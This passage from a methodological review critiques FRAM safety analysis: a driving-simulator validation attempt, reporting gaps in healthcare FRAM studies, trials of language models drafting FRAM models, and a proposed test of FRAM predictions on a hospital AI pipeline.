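The team regarded 70 per cent as sufficient. The model reached this for the erratic vehicle except in fog and rain, but never for the faster oncoming cars. Similar totals could also include different errors. Without the countdown, predictions about oncoming cars were equally accurate in clear weather and in fog, but the outcome differed for a third of the functions. The four possible outcomes were a hit (a change was predicted and occurred), a false alarm (a change was predicted but did not occur), a miss (a change occurred but was not predicted) and a correct rejection (no change was predicted and none occurred).

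The best results are also weaker than they look. The published rates and lists of errors imply these counts for clear weather without the countdown:

| Disturbance | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct rejections | Model right | "Everything changes" right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic vehicle ahead | 22 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 79% | 96% |
| Faster oncoming cars | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 53% | 60% |

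Guessing that every function would change would have been more accurate than using the model. By the same calculation, that guess also beats the model in nine of the other ten combinations. The team used plain accuracy because they considered the usually recommended measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, too harsh for such a large model. On that measure, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the two rows score about −0.09 and 0.05.

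The test is probably partly at fault. The researchers based their limit for normal variation on a 95 per cent confidence interval. If this was the usual interval for an average, then with 20 drivers it extended only about half a standard deviation either side of the average, and two undisturbed drives by the same person could easily differ by more. Nearly every function would then appear to change, regardless of the traffic. The researchers acknowledge that repeating the undisturbed drives would have shown how much variation was normal, but say this would have taken too long.

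A more basic defence of the method is that functional resonance comes from variations that coincide, and Grabbe's team disturbed only two functions, one at a time. A coupling with no visible effect alone might matter when several inputs vary together. This is a fair point, and the team makes it too, but it could excuse any false alarm unless somebody tests the combinations. Testing every combination of the 210 foreground functions is impractical.

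The team concluded that such experiments can calibrate a FRAM model but cannot validate it. In calibration, analysts choose a few important functions, check their couplings and correct any that are wrong. Here, the couplings to 13 functions needed correction. Testing the corrected model would require new drives, since the corrections came from the old ones. The team advises against using the approach for final decisions on safety-critical designs, and could not tell whether the weakness lay in the method or in how they had applied it. Because people drove in every test, the results neither support nor contradict the experts' ratings of the automated car.

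### What healthcare studies report

Most published FRAM models are much smaller, and their predictions are seldom tested. *Building a functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) in healthcare* (Luijcks, Bazuin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 68 papers and counted a step as reported if the paper covered at least one aspect of it.

| Step | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|
| Describe the functions | 68 |
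| Describe how outputs could vary | 45 |
| Follow how variations combine | 30 |
| Draw consequences | 28 |
| All four | 20 |

Even by this generous count, fewer than half the studies reported anything on how variations combine, the step that gives the method its name.

The studies also defined variability differently. Thirteen defined it as variation in a function that affected other functions, ten as variation without mentioning any effect, and four as differences between people's actions. Twelve used other definitions. One team might therefore call a pharmacist's review highly variable because her reviews take between twenty seconds and five minutes, while another might do so because two pharmacists work differently.

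Fifty-eight studies explained how they derived the functions from their data, and 50 used more than one source. Interviews were the most common source (55 studies), while only 29 studies observed the work. The lack of observation is a weakness in a method meant to capture work-as-done, because people may not notice their own shortcuts. In 18 studies, at least two authors analysed the data independently, but only one study mentioned measuring how well they agreed. Forty studies checked the model with people involved in the work.

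Analysts used the time aspect least, even in seven studies that concluded time was important. If the invented hospital's analysts did the same, they would miss the link between the drug round and the hurried review. At most a third of the diagrams included a technological function, so analysts have little experience from hospital studies in modelling functions like "draft the answer".

Authors may have done more than they reported, and Luijcks and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies because no valid tool exists for doing so. They also suggest that which steps are necessary may depend on a study's aim. Most of the studies set out to understand a process, its variability or everyday practice, and describing the functions may be enough to understand a process. The Danish intensive care staff, for example, found the gaps in their draft guideline from the model alone. This argument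 is weaker for the eight studies that gave advice without reporting how variations combine, because even if the advice is sound, they reported no analysis of functional resonance to support it.

### Computational and reflexive uses

*Operationalising FRAM in Healthcare* (Sujan, Pickup and colleagues, 2022) offers the fullest defence of models that differ between analysts. The team examined five of their own published studies and distinguished two ways of using the method.

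In computational FRAM, the analyst assumes that the system can be described fairly objectively, sometimes with numbers. One of the five studies modelled a neurosurgery unit in 64 functions, surveyed 15 staff about how each function varied, and fed the answers into a simulation. The work took 320 person-hours. Sujan and colleagues accept that different analysts taking this approach should produce largely similar models.

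In reflexive FRAM, analysts use the model to explore with staff how they experience their work. A study of surgical patients whose condition worsens drew on 31 interviews and two workshops, and its analysts did not sort variation into wanted and unwanted. Each account reflects one person's position at one time, and two analysts can reasonably arrive at different accounts. But they must examine how their own assumptions shaped those accounts.

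Computational studies should therefore meet the two tests that FRAM has so far not passed, which are whether analysts agree with one another and whether predictions prove correct. The overtaking model belongs in this group because it ranks functions by score. It would be unfair to hold a reflexive study to those tests, but it should show where each claim comes from and whether staff recognise their work in the model. In a study of blood-thinning drugs before surgery, the analysts kept interviewing until three consecutive conversations added no new function, then took the models back to staff at both hospitals. A reflexive study that recommends changes should also check whether they helped. The blood-thinner study, like others among the five, ended before anyone had tried its suggestions.

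Analysts can use this distinction to defend an analysis only if they say in advance which kind it is. Sujan and colleagues see no hard division between reflexive and computational models, which is reasonable, but a team should not present a ranked list of risks as a finding and then call the model one perspective among several when a prediction fails. In the invented hospital, a reflexive model would be enough to start a discussion between pharmacists and software engineers. If managers used a model to argue that the assistant was safe enough to switch on, that model would have to meet the computational standard.

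### Language models as analysts' aids

Language models can draft a FRAM model in minutes. *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, by Sujan, Slater and Crumpton, describes an early trial with tools that newer models have since replaced. Google Bard modelled emergency CT scans in an English hospital. It listed eight functions, from requesting the scan to documenting the findings, but none of them moved the patient to the scanner. An author who knew the pathway noticed the gap, and Bard then added three functions, including assigning a porter. Bard also included many aspects that no other function supplied, and a considerable number remained after the analyst told it to remove them all.

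Bard's examples of variability were mostly errors, misunderstandings and broken protocols. It overlooked the trade-off a radiologist makes between assessing new requests and reporting on completed scans, the kind of ordinary adjustment FRAM is meant to find. Its recommendations were generic. It did better when asked to criticise its own model as a radiographer would, pointing out staff shortages and that scheduling is less linear than the model showed.

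The authors also used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to model aircraft moving around an airport and study runway incursions. They had limited experience of air traffic control and relied on ChatGPT for background knowledge. One of the model's 14 functions, taxiing to the runway, had take-off clearance as its input. Pilots normally taxi to a holding point and wait there for permission to enter the runway, so the model had the wrong order at the step where incursions happen. An analyst who depends on ChatGPT for background knowledge would have difficulty noticing this error. The suggested remedies, such as double checks and better signs, were also traditional.

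Sujan and colleagues reply that these tools are meant for interactive use, in which an expert can find the gaps and ask again, so the useful question is how the tools can help. The CT case supports this, though the airport case shows its limit. Two of the three authors have an interest in the method's use, one as head of a company that sells FRAM training and the other through a not-for-profit group that supports users.

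ChatGPT and Gemini produced poor analyses when they worked without an expert. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) had each model carry out a FRAM analysis and a System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe control actions. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and kept better to the requested format, but neither model used systems thinking or built on its own earlier answers. Failing to build on earlier answers is especially damaging in FRAM, because the third step depends on the functions and ratings from the first two.

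Better instructions can fix some of the formal errors. In *How System Analysts Can Utilise LLM's to Generate Initial System Models*, Slater has a language model write a file that opens in the FRAM Model Visualiser. Each hand-off is listed under the same name as the output of one function and an input of the next, which should prevent the unconnected aspects that Bard left. But a model whose functions are linked only from output to input is a flowchart, as Hollnagel warns. Slater demonstrates the approach on making tea and preparing a ferry for departure, and reports no comparison with models built by people.

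*Domain-specific large language model-driven risk analysis of battery energy storage systems* (2026) uses a specialised language model to generate the FRAM model, which the researchers then convert into a Bayesian network, a diagram of events linked by conditional probabilities. They aim to rely less on subjective expert judgement, and say they validated the method on recent battery accidents. If the language model was trained on reports of those accidents, a good match would be weak evidence that the method works. The method also still depends on the judgement of whoever wrote the training texts and the prompts.

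A language model could still make the repeat test quick, because it can build the same functional resonance model fifty times in an afternoon. Close agreement would show that the tool was consistent, but all fifty versions could leave out the same person, such as the porter.

### The test that AI pipelines still lack

No published study appears to have compared the predictions a FRAM analyst made before an AI pipeline went into service with what the pipeline then did. Such a test would be easier than the one with drivers, because engineers can replay the same questions and disturb the software steps one at a time or together.

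In the invented hospital, the analysts would first write down and date their predictions of which outputs each disturbance should change, which should stay the same, and which combinations of disturbances should do more harm than their separate effects suggest. Engineers would then run past questions through the pipeline without sending the answers to the ward. They could make the search miss a passage, the kidney lookup take fourteen seconds, and the drafting step use a different model version. With each of these three steps either normal or disturbed, there are eight combinations, so the engineers could test each one hundreds of times. They would also repeat the undisturbed runs to measure ordinary variation, which Grabbe's team lacked the resources to do. Pharmacists would review drafts with planted errors, both with ample time and when hurried.

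The predictions should then be tested against simpler ones during a trial period in which a second pharmacist checks every answer before it leaves the pharmacy. At the rates invented for the hospital example, an analyst who knew only the monthly averages would expect the first pharmacist to approve 45 answers without a kidney warning in 2,500 questions that needed one. An analyst who recognised that the rush before the drug round affects the search, the lookup and the review together would expect 65. The actual count would usually be close enough to one figure to rule out the other.

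A count near 65 would support the FRAM analysts if they had identified the rush before seeing any logs. It would be much weaker support for the method if a second team, using an ordinary flowchart, had identified it too. The hospital would also have to repeat the exercise after changing model versions, since the driving experiment gives little reason to expect predictions to hold under new conditions.
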